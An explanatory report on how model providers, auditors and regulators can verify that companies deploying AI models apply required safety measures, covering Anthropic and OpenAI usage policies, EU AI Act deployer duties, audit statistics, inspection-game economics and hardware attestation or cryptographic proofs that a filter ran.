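# Verifying that companies deploying AI models apply the safety measures required of them

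## What deployers are required to do and who can see whether they do it

Many people use large AI models through products built by other companies. A symptom checker, a bank's help chat or a tool that ranks job applications may work by sending requests to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The company that supplies the model is the provider. The business or public body that builds the model into a product, or uses it in its own decisions, is the deployer. Providers attach conditions to access, which may require a deployer to filter the model's inputs and outputs, have a qualified person check certain outputs, or tell people that AI is involved. The European Union is adding similar duties by law.

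Verification means gathering evidence, beyond the deployer's own word, that a required measure is in place and operating. Without it there is only self-certification, in which the deployer states that it complies and nobody checks. Much of the difficulty is that a model provider can see requests arrive at its servers and answers leave them, but cannot see the reviewer's work, the notice on the screen or the rejection letter.

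### From provider to end user

For example, a software firm might use Anthropic's model Claude, accessed through a cloud platform, to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and then sell the tool to employers. The cloud platform is an intermediary. The applicant counts as an end user because the employer's decision affects them, even if they never use the tool. The software firm that built the tool and the employer that uses it to make decisions are both deployers, and each can easily assume that the other is doing the checking.

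A contract binds only the parties to it, so each company in the chain has to pass the condition on. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its services, including customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of other companies' products. Anthropic's means of enforcement are narrower. It can warn a customer, slow or limit its access, or cut it off, but the employer in the example has no account with Anthropic. If the software firm leaves the duty of human review out of its contracts with employers, the employer may never learn of it, and Anthropic can restrict only the software firm's access.

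It is hard to say how many deployers there are. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers a related group, the companies and individuals who modify someone else's model, and puts their number in the thousands. It cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late 2023. Those figures cover only one intermediary and are three years old. The paper also points out that downstream firms know only part of how the model was developed, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee everything others will do to it.

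### Anthropic's conditions since November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the version now in force, took effect on 12 November. It prohibits everyone from certain uses, such as weapons development and fraud, and imposes duties on uses that can affect a person's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood, or access to housing, education or essential services. The duties are harder to verify because a deployer has to act to meet them, not just avoid prohibited uses.

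Anthropic's main requirement is that a qualified person "meaningfully review" the output before a deployer gives an individual advice they might rely on, or acts on a recommendation about them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the output, training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. A junior clerk who clicks through a queue of rejections without the power to reverse them does not meet this requirement.

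The deployer must also tell the individual clearly that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but it does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

When equipment such as a vehicle, an industrial press or a drug pump acts on a model's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, when that person steps in or when the connection to Anthropic's service drops. Limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must be set in the equipment or in a separate controller, where the model's output cannot alter them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists these controls among the additions to the policy. They are probably the easiest requirements to test on site, since an inspector can unplug the network cable and see whether the machine stops.

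The review and disclosure duties apply in eleven areas:

1. Legal: advice on a person's rights, obligations or liability, and documents for them to sign or file.
2. Medical: diagnosis, treatment, dosage and the reading of symptoms or test results, including in mental health.
3. Finance: personal recommendations on specific investments, and personal tax advice or returns.
4. Credit: decisions on loans and credit limits, and the scores behind them.
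5. Insurance: underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage and cancellation.
6. Housing: decisions on rental and purchase applications, evictions and foreclosures.
7. Employment: screening, hiring, promotion, shifts, pay, performance and discipline.
8. Education and credentials: admissions, the grading of decisive exams (multiple-choice tests aside), professional licences and findings of misconduct.
9. Healthcare access: triage, waiting lists and eligibility for treatment.
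10. Public benefits and services: eligibility and amounts.
11. Legal status and adjudication: the outcome of civil, administrative and arbitral matters, and immigration, asylum or citizenship status.

Criminal justice is missing from the list because Anthropic bans decisions in that field outright.

The duties do not cover general information, wellness content, explanations of advice a qualified person has already given, internal drafting or summarising that is not itself the recommendation, carrying out a decision a person has already made, or business operations that concern no specific individual. Certain wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit, also need no reviewer, but a partial approval does not count as favourable.

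Internal summarising is the awkward case for verification. One recruiter may ask Claude to summarise forty CVs and then read every CV, while another may ask for the same summaries and reject everyone whose summary looks weak. Anthropic receives the same text in both cases, but whether the duty applies depends on what the recruiter does next.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the duties to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. Under that wording, the software firm in the example could have argued that it was exempt because its rankings went only to employers. Under the 2026 text, the duties depend instead on whether the output advises or decides about an individual, and the list explicitly includes the ranking of candidates. The list no longer includes journalism, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI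 answers* on the day the policy took effect.

Every consumer-facing chatbot must disclose that it is AI, at the start of each session or in the interface, even if the use is not high-risk. Anthropic can loosen its terms by contract for some government customers, and through verification programmes for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The policy provides very few ways to prove compliance. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team carries out detection and monitoring, but the policy does not require anyone to record reviews, certify that they take place or give an auditor access.

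### OpenAI's conditions, and what one intermediary passes on

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, reach a similar result by banning customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The twelve areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's and add some, such as critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. The policies also ban offering tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

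OpenAI's policies specify less than Anthropic's. Outside licensed advice, they don't define who may act as reviewer, require that the reviewer be able to overturn the output, or impose a general duty to tell the affected person about the AI. An auditor would therefore have fewer requirements to check a deployer against.

OpenAI once kept a register of what people built on its models. The changelog below its policies records an "App Review" system in 2022. In October of that year OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. The 2026 version of the policies requires OpenAI's review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. A firm that builds a feature on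 a model, such as one for hiring or lending, does not need the approval required of intermediaries. OpenAI therefore reviews the intermediary but relies on other means for most of the deployers that use it.

The conditions on using a model can change when another company passes them on to deployers. Databricks, a data platform that offers OpenAI's models to its customers, hosts an earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* on its documentation site, alongside its own *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements*. In that list, "high risk" refers to features of the software. An application with a chat function must keep to a topic, so that people cannot ask the model whatever they like. If outsiders can reach the application, the deployer must use multi-factor authentication or log user identities or IP addresses. A person must review generated code before it goes into production,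 and the deployer must either restrict code generation to internal users or monitor for misuse itself. Image inputs must be low-risk and on topic.

The mitigation list does not mention hiring, credit or medicine, so a deployer that read only the list could follow all of it and still break OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions. Databricks makes its customers responsible for putting the measures in place, and the list includes no request for evidence that they have.

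### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the same words differently. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The software firm with the ranking tool is therefore a provider under EU law, and the employer is the deployer.

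Article 26 of the AI Act sets the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep for at least six months any automatically generated logs under their control. If a system listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as employment, education and credit, makes or helps make a decision about people, the deployer must inform them.

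These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported. For AI inside regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Until December 2027, a supplier's contract, and perhaps data-protection law, may require an employer in Paris to have a person check AI rankings, but Article 26 does not.

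The transparency duties in Article 50 took effect sooner, on 2 August 2026. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed it would enforce the article from that day. System providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty to label text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exemption lets a publisher replace a visible label with a review that readers cannot verify.

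### Existence, effectiveness and misuse

Whether a measure exists, whether it works, and whether end users misuse the product are separate questions, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Suppose a deployer must keep requests for phishing emails out of its writing assistant. The filter exists if it runs on live traffic, which a line in a settings file does not establish. It is effective if it stops most of the requests it should stop. Misuse is what users do. If users send a million forbidden requests and the filter catches 99 per cent, 10,000 still get through, so a provider reading the traffic will find plenty of misuse even though the deployer has met its obligation. A second deployer may have no filter at all, yet its traffic will show no misuse if its users never ask for phishing emails.

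Human review can also be in place without being effective. An employer may have a reviewer who opens every ranking but approves each one after four seconds, and who almost certainly catches nothing. Because Anthropic's condition includes the word "meaningfully", it partly covers whether the review is effective, so proof that a reviewer was present is not proof of compliance.

Providers are best equipped to find misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their enforcement largely as monitoring. Traffic is good evidence of what people ask a model to do, but much weaker evidence that a deployer lacks a required reviewer.

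### What each party can observe

Who can see whether a deployer applies a required measure depends on the measure and on the observer's place in the chain. In this table, "auditor" means an outsider whom the deployer has given access to its records, systems and staff.

| Measure | Provider | Auditor | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter run by the provider | Existence directly; effectiveness by testing its own traffic | Little at the deployer's premises; needs access to the provider | Some refusals, with no sign of what caused them |
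| Filter run by the deployer | Requests that got past an input filter; nothing of an output filter | Settings, logs and the result of test inputs on the day of the visit | Whether a forbidden request succeeds; not which safeguard stopped it |
| Human review | Almost nothing, because it happens after the answer has left | Review records, time spent, share of outputs changed, reviewers' qualifications; attention only by inference | The final advice or decision |
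| Disclosure | Instructions to the model to disclose, if the deployer sends any; otherwise only what any visitor sees | Screens, letter templates and samples of what people received | The notice itself, if there is one |

The provider has first-hand knowledge only of its own filter. It can make inferences about a deployer's input filter from the requests that get through. A steady flow of forbidden requests suggests that the filter is weak or absent, but a clean flow may mean either a good filter or harmless customers. These inferences require access to the traffic, and under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after answering, it cannot go back over old traffic. A deployer's output filter leaves no trace on the provider's side, so Anthropic might see Claude produce something it should not have and never learn whether the deployer caught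 it.

A provider can move filters onto its own servers and monitor them there, but the high-risk rules rely mostly on measures it cannot move, such as assigning a qualified reviewer or notifying a job applicant.

Anyone can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is AI by opening the chat and looking for the notice. Disclosure is harder to check when a company uses AI to make decisions about people. A job applicant whose rejection letter does not mention AI cannot tell whether the employer used none or used it without saying so. The people this duty protects therefore cannot easily notice a breach, and would need some other clue to complain about one.

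Auditors do well in the table on the assumption that they have access. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy gives outside auditors a right of access, so it would have to come from another contract or from public law. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, deployers will have to cooperate with the authorities. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance will also have to file an assessment that describes their human oversight. Because deployers write this assessment themselves, it is closer to self-certification than to an audit. For most Annex III systems, the provider also assesses conformity itself, without an outside body, according to the text in Osborne Clarke. There are also few technical standards to check against. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the harmonised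 standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The strongest inspection powers in the amended Act belong to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data. But for systems built on general-purpose models, the Office has exclusive authority only where the same company or group developed both the model and the system. That authority covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. It doesn't cover an employer that ranks applicants with another firm's tool built on Anthropic's model, so national authorities oversee that employer.

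## Theory: how many checks are needed, and when they deter

Even an auditor with full access cannot visit thousands of deployers. The number of visits it needs depends on their purpose. A few dozen are enough to learn whether violations are common. Finding the particular deployers at fault takes far more, and giving the rest a reason to comply usually does too.

### What a random sample can establish

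Suppose a share p of deployers lack a required filter, and an auditor picks deployers at random. Each check finds no violation with probability 1 − p, so n independent checks all find none with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one violator is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 200 of a provider's 2,000 deployers (10 per cent) have no filter, 30 random checks will find at least one violator with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. The provider would almost certainly learn that it had a problem, but it would identify only about three of the 200 violators on average. To find half of them by random checking, it would have to check about half of all its deployers.

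The same formula gives an upper limit on the violation rate, p, when checks find no violations. After n clean checks, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the logarithm is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Thirty clean checks therefore put the violation rate below about 10 per cent, which still leaves room for nearly 200 violators among 2,000 deployers. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean checks. The size of the market hardly affects these figures, so 300 clean checks support almost the same claim about 200,000 deployers as about 2,000.

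These figures assume that a check always detects a missing filter. If checks detect half of missing filters, thirty checks find a violator only 79 per cent of the time, and thirty clean checks show that the violation rate is below 20 per cent rather than below 10 per cent.

These calculations also assume a random draw from a complete list. Checking thirty customers of one reseller, all running the settings the reseller gave them, is closer to making one check than thirty. An employer that bought its ranking tool from a software firm would not be on Anthropic's customer list, so Anthropic would never draw it, however many names it drew.

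### False accusations

Audits also wrongly flag some compliant deployers. Suppose a provider checks all 2,000 deployers with a test that flags 95 per cent of those that lack the filter (its sensitivity) and clears 98 per cent of those that have it (its specificity).

| | 10% lack the filter | 1% lack the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 190 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
| Compliant deployers flagged | 36 of 1,800 | about 40 of 1,980 |
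| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 32% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but a flag is less reliable when more deployers comply. When violations are rare, compliant deployers are so numerous that a 2 per cent error rate among them produces more flags than the real violators do. A provider that automatically suspended every flagged customer would be mostly right when violations are common and mostly wrong when they are rare.

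Rechecking helps a lot and takes little work, since only about 59 deployers need a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, about 18 violators and one compliant deployer fail both, so 96 per cent of the remaining accusations are right. Making the errors independent is difficult, however. A poison-control service whose ordinary questions look like forbidden requests will probably fail a second test of the same traffic, so the recheck should use a different kind of evidence, such as the filter's settings.

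False alarms also affect the small sample. If every company complied, thirty checks with this test would still produce at least one flag 45 per cent of the time.

### Auditors who stop early or change course

The 3/n rule assumes that the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance. In practice, auditors look at the first results, follow up whatever seems odd, and stop when they are satisfied or out of money. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this invalidates an ordinary significance test. An auditor who recalculates the result after every observation, and stops as soon as it looks significant, will eventually report a failure in a system that has none.

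Their alternative treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, test by test, that the system will fail. The odds are set so that the money does not grow on average if the system meets its standard. In that case, a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α to at most α, no matter when the auditor stops or how it picks the next test. An auditor that accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false accusation can therefore declare a failure once its money reaches 20 units.

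Suppose a filter must stop at least 90 per cent of forbidden requests, and the auditor suspects that it stops only 60 per cent. Each miss multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each request stopped multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the filter really stops 90 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three misses in the first five tests raise the stake from 1 to about 28, and the auditor can stop there.

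An auditor can also use early results to decide what to test next. Zhou and colleagues test the claim that a system meets its standard on every sizeable group of inputs, so an auditor who sees one forbidden request in Polish get through may switch to testing Polish. They tried this on an AI pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but between 58 and 100 per cent depending on the category. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor told in advance where the weakness was could need as few as 15 to 25 observations.

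An auditor can stop early to fail a deployer, but not to pass one. To pass a system, the auditor has to reject the hypothesis that its own search will eventually turn up a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do this with useful power before the auditor has used up a budget of checks set beforehand. The reliability of a pass also depends on how the auditor searched. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weak spot. Because an adaptive auditor deliberately looks for failures, its results cannot be used to estimate the average violation rate, so a provider that wants the 3/n limit still needs a random sample.

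### When audits deter

So far this section has treated the share of violators as fixed, but deployers choose whether to comply and can manipulate what the auditor sees. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party may have manipulated.

A deployer that cares only about money will comply if

audit probability × detection probability × loss if caught > cost of complying.

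Some invented figures show how demanding this is. Suppose the filter costs $50,000 a year, an audit detects a missing filter 80 per cent of the time, and a deployer that is caught loses $400,000, mostly from rebuilding its product on another model. If the provider audits thirty of its 2,000 deployers a year, each has a 1.5 per cent chance of being audited. The expected loss from leaving the filter out is 0.015 × 0.8 × $400,000, or $4,800, which is less than a tenth of what the filter costs. Thirty audits therefore give deployers almost no reason to fix a problem, even though they were nearly certain to reveal one. To make leaving the filter out unprofitable, the provider would have to audit just over 15.6 per cent of deployers, or 313 a year.

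It could instead raise the loss to about $4.2 million and keep to thirty audits. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) traces this idea to the economist Gary Becker, who suggested in 1968 combining the highest possible penalty with the lowest possible chance of being caught. Model providers cannot raise the loss very far. The harshest sanction in Anthropic's policy is cutting a customer off, so the customer loses roughly what it costs to move to a competitor. For a small firm that can switch models in an afternoon, that may be close to nothing.

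False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a deployer that might be punished anyway gains less from complying. Deterrence depends on the probability of detecting a violation minus the probability of a false accusation. If 30 per cent of audits of compliant deployers led to false accusations, the audit rate needed in the example would rise from 15.6 to 25 per cent.

A provider whose budget is too small to deter every deployer may do better by concentrating its audits. A hundred audits spread over 2,000 deployers give each a 5 per cent chance of a visit, which deters nobody in the example. If the provider instead announces in advance that all hundred will fall on one sector of 600 deployers, each has a 16.7 per cent chance, and all 600 have reason to comply. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that intermittent bursts of intense policing can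 be part of the best strategy for a range of police objectives, and reports support for the theory in Belgian data on speeding. Crackdowns probably suit filters better than human review, because a deployer is likely to leave a filter running once it has built one but can send its reviewers back to other work when the crackdown ends.

### The inspection game

The deterrence condition takes the audit rate as given, but the provider chooses that rate. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a reasoning opponent as if it were the weather. In Tsebelis's example, a driver decides whether to speed while the police decide whether to patrol. Similarly, a deployer decides whether to apply the required safety measures while the provider decides how often to audit.

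Suppose an audit costs the provider $5,000, and catching a violator saves it $100,000 in harm and embarrassment. With the earlier figures, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the deployer's listed first.

| | Provider audits | Provider does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer omits the filter | −$320,000; +$75,000 | $0; $0 |
| Deployer runs the filter | −$50,000; −$5,000 | −$50,000; $0 |

No cell is stable. If the provider always audits, deployers run the filter. If they all run it, audits are a waste and the provider stops. If it stops, deployers drop the filter, and then auditing pays again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides mix, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

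- The deployer is indifferent when the audit rate × $320,000 = $50,000, so the provider audits 15.6 per cent of the time.
- The provider is indifferent when the violation rate × $80,000 = $5,000, so 6.25 per cent of deployers omit the filter.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also allows for an inspector who sometimes misses a violation, and reaches the same kind of equilibrium, with some inspection and some violation.

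If the loss to a deployer that is caught doubles, the audit rate needed to keep deployers indifferent falls by half, to 7.8 per cent. The violation rate stays at 6.25 per cent, because the provider's calculation doesn't include the deployer's loss. This is Tsebelis's result that a higher penalty lowers the frequency of enforcement but leaves the frequency of violations unchanged. Rewards have the same effect. If the provider subsidised the filter, it would audit less, and as many deployers as before would go without the filter. Cheaper audits do reduce violations in this game. If the cost of an audit falls from $5,000 to $2,500, the violation rate halves.

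Many economists and political scientists found this hard to accept. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the result holds in some cases but not in others. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argued that it holds only when choices are all-or-nothing and changes in payoffs are small, and that it fails altogether when the enforcer moves first. Tsebelis (1993) answered with a model in which even large changes in penalties have no effect. Franckx then analysed a version in which offenders choose among several levels of spending on compliance, and partly agreed with each side. In that version, small changes in fines do not change behaviour, but large ones can move everyone to a different equilibrium.

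The filter example has such a jump. If being caught costs a deployer only $60,000, the expected loss when an audit is certain is $48,000, which is less than the price of the filter, so every deployer omits it. Raising the loss to $400,000 cuts violations from 100 per cent to 6.25 per cent, but raising it further does not reduce them any more. Larger penalties therefore help only until the expected loss under a certain audit exceeds the price of complying, and a customer who can easily switch providers may lose too little to reach that point.

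### Whether a provider can commit to auditing

The objection about who moves first matters most in practice. Suppose the provider announces that it will audit 16 per cent of deployers every year, and the deployers believe it. Omitting the filter now costs a deployer $51,200 on average, so they all comply. The provider does almost the same number of audits as in the equilibrium above, but violations fall from 6.25 per cent to zero.

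Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds the same effect, known as inspector leadership, when an inspector must spread a limited number of visits over time. If the inspector can commit to its random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. In a simple case, with one visit to make in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, von Stengel's formula gives a 1 in 13 chance of a visit in the first month. If no visit has happened yet, the chance rises to 1 in 3 by the eleventh month and to certainty in the twelfth. However, a deployer visited in March knows it won't be visited again until the new year, so a provider should keep some chance of a second visit.

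Even with a committed inspector, giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law can make violations more frequent. *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) analyses a variant of the game in which this happens.

A model provider probably could not make such a promise believable on its own. If the promise works, the provider spends $1.6 million a year on 320 audits that find nothing, and it will be tempted to cut them quietly. It also earns money from the customers it is supposed to catch. If cutting off a violator costs the provider $50,000 in profit, a catch is worth only $50,000 to it, and the equilibrium violation rate without commitment doubles to 12.5 per cent. If the lost profit exceeds $93,750, an audit is never worth its cost, so the provider stops auditing, and deployers can work out that it has. Other things being equal, enforcement is likely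 to be weakest against the biggest customers, although a violation by a big customer may also do more harm and so be worth more to catch. The provider could keep the revenue by only warning violators, but then violators would lose very little by being caught.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy commits the company to any audit rate. Such a commitment would be more credible if outsiders could check that the provider kept it. For instance, the provider could publish how many audits it carried out and let an independent body randomly select whom to audit. Who pays the auditor also matters, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed (see the evidence on supply chains).

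### When a duty on the deployer makes the product less safe

All of this assumes that more compliance by deployers makes products safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how that assumption can fail once the company that makes the model adjusts its own effort. The paper considers a general-purpose developer, which corresponds to the provider here, and a downstream firm that adapts and sells the technology.

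In the simplest version, the developer brings the product to safety level x at a cost of x². The downstream firm then raises the safety level to y at a cost of (y − x)². Customers value safety, so the product earns revenue y, which the two firms split equally. The developer's profit is y/2 − x² and the downstream firm's is y/2 − (y − x)².

Without regulation, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives from the developer, because adding more would cost it more than it earns. The developer cannot change this amount, so any cut in its own investment lowers the final safety level equally. The developer also invests 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5 and each firm makes 0.1875.

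Now a regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. Because the downstream firm must now reach 0.49 whatever it receives from the developer, the developer invests nothing, and its profit rises to 0.245. The downstream firm has to do all the safety work and makes about 0.005, barely enough to stay in business. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

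That drop is small, but other floors cause larger ones. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a floor just above 0.375 cuts its safety by a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect because the developer prefers its original plan. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split of the revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the downstream firm makes the product less safe.

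In the full model, the firms also choose how much to invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues prove in a revised version of the paper that some weak floor on the downstream firm still backfires whenever both firms would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. They also find that a floor on the developer alone never backfires. Floors on both firms can backfire if they are weak and fall mainly on the downstream firm, but well-chosen floors help everybody. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream firm, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms would not have reached this outcome without regulation because neither could trust the other to do its part.

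In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule that covers only downstream firms to one that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. Laufer cautions that the theoretical model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It depends heavily on the assumption that one firm's safety work can replace the other's. That is plausible for filters, since a provider may put less effort into training an AI model to refuse if it expects deployers to screen requests. It is less plausible for disclosure, because no amount of work on the AI model lets a job applicant know that an employer used it.

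The model also assumes that the downstream firm obeys. Suppose the floor is 0.49, the developer has cut its effort to zero because it expects compliance, and the downstream firm cheats. The downstream firm adds only the 0.25 it prefers, earns 0.0625 instead of 0.005, and sells a product half as safe as it would have been with no rule. With floors of 0.5 and 1, a downstream firm that cheats this way still sells a product with a safety level of 0.75, because the developer has contributed 0.5. Using two floors therefore depends much less on verifying thousands of deployers, and a regulator has only a handful of large developers to check.

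## Technical demonstrations: can a deployer prove that its filter ran?

An audit shows what a deployer's system was doing on the day of the visit. If the deployer's computers attached evidence to every answer that its filter ran, a provider could check every answer instead of a sample. Researchers have prototyped two ways to do this. Remote attestation relies on a signature from the hardware and adds little delay. Cryptographic proofs of the computation need no special hardware but are far slower, even after large speed gains in 2026.

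### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everyone else with access to the machine, including its owner. Phones use one to protect biometric data, and cloud companies rent them out under the name "confidential computing". The isolated area is called an enclave. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running in the enclave. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the procedure:

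1. When the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program takes a request, produces a response, and hands the hardware a second hash, computed from the request and the response together.
3. The hardware puts both hashes into one document and signs it. The signing key belongs to the platform, and a certificate from its operator or manufacturer, such as Amazon or Intel, shows that the key is genuine.
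4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to that certificate, that the measurement equals the hash of the approved program, and that the second hash matches the request it sent and the response it received. If the program's source code is public, anyone can compute the approved value.

The second hash stops a deployer from running the filter once and attaching the same document to every later answer. It has to cover both the request and the response. In Jin and colleagues' demonstration chatbot, the hash covered only the response, so a deployer could take an attested "Yes, that is safe" from one conversation and use it to answer a different question. A verifier can also send a random number with each request and require it in the signed document, which proves the document is new.

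### A filter inside an enclave

Jin and colleagues designed their system to catch a developer who advertises a filter and then skips or misconfigures it. An open-source program, the wrapper, contains the filter and its settings, and the hardware measures both. The developer's product loads afterwards as a private input, so its prompts can stay secret. The product can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the filter to inputs, outputs and tool use.

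They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Responses and filter checks took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server. Producing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying one took 0.005 seconds. The enclave needed a machine that costs 18.5 times as much to rent as a basic one ($0.19 an hour instead of $0.01), but the difference is only about $1,600 a year.

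The team then changed a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed document, and the response shown to the user. Verification detected all 210 attempts. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work as designed. They did not include attacks on the enclave, because the threat model assumes that Amazon measures programs correctly and protects its keys.

One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, is a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. It ran on an outside service that the wrapper called over the internet, so the attestation showed only that the wrapper had called the service. The verifier still had to trust the service to run the right model. To remove the need for that trust, a deployer would have to run the classifier in an enclave too.

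### Adding a test score

A valid attestation shows that a filter ran, not that it works. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were safe. A valid proof that the filter ran could have accompanied every unsafe message it missed. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, and point out that a dishonest developer can study an open-source filter and practise getting past it.

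*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes a way to attach evidence of quality to an attestation. The auditor loads an encrypted test into an enclave and the company loads its encrypted model, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed document linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. When someone later uses the model, they receive an attestation that the model answering them is the one that earned that score.

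Schnabl and colleagues built this for language models, but it would also suit filters. A deployer could keep its filter private, which makes it harder for users to practise getting past it, and still show that the filter had stopped, for example, 93 per cent of an auditor's secret test requests. The score would be only as informative as the test, and would be weak evidence of how well the filter stops tricks that users invent later.

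Their prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same size as Llama Guard 3, produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second in the enclave, against 202 for the uncompressed version on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU. Giving up the GPU therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, while the enclave itself roughly doubled it. Some newer GPUs support confidential computing, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to reduce the total overhead to as little as fivefold.

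### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular computation gave a particular result, without revealing secret inputs such as a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The prover needs no special chip, and the verifier need not trust a manufacturer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main parts of such a proof:

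- **Commitment.** The prover publishes a short fingerprint of the weights and cannot change the weights afterwards without detection.
- **Sumcheck.** Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum. With the sumcheck protocol, the two sides can check a total of 2^n terms in n steps. At each step the prover supplies a simple polynomial, the verifier picks a number at random, and the sum still to be checked becomes half as long. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 steps, and a prover with a false total will almost certainly fail.
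- **Lookup.** Some steps are awkward to express as sums and products. For these, the prover shows that every pair of input and output it used appears in an agreed table.

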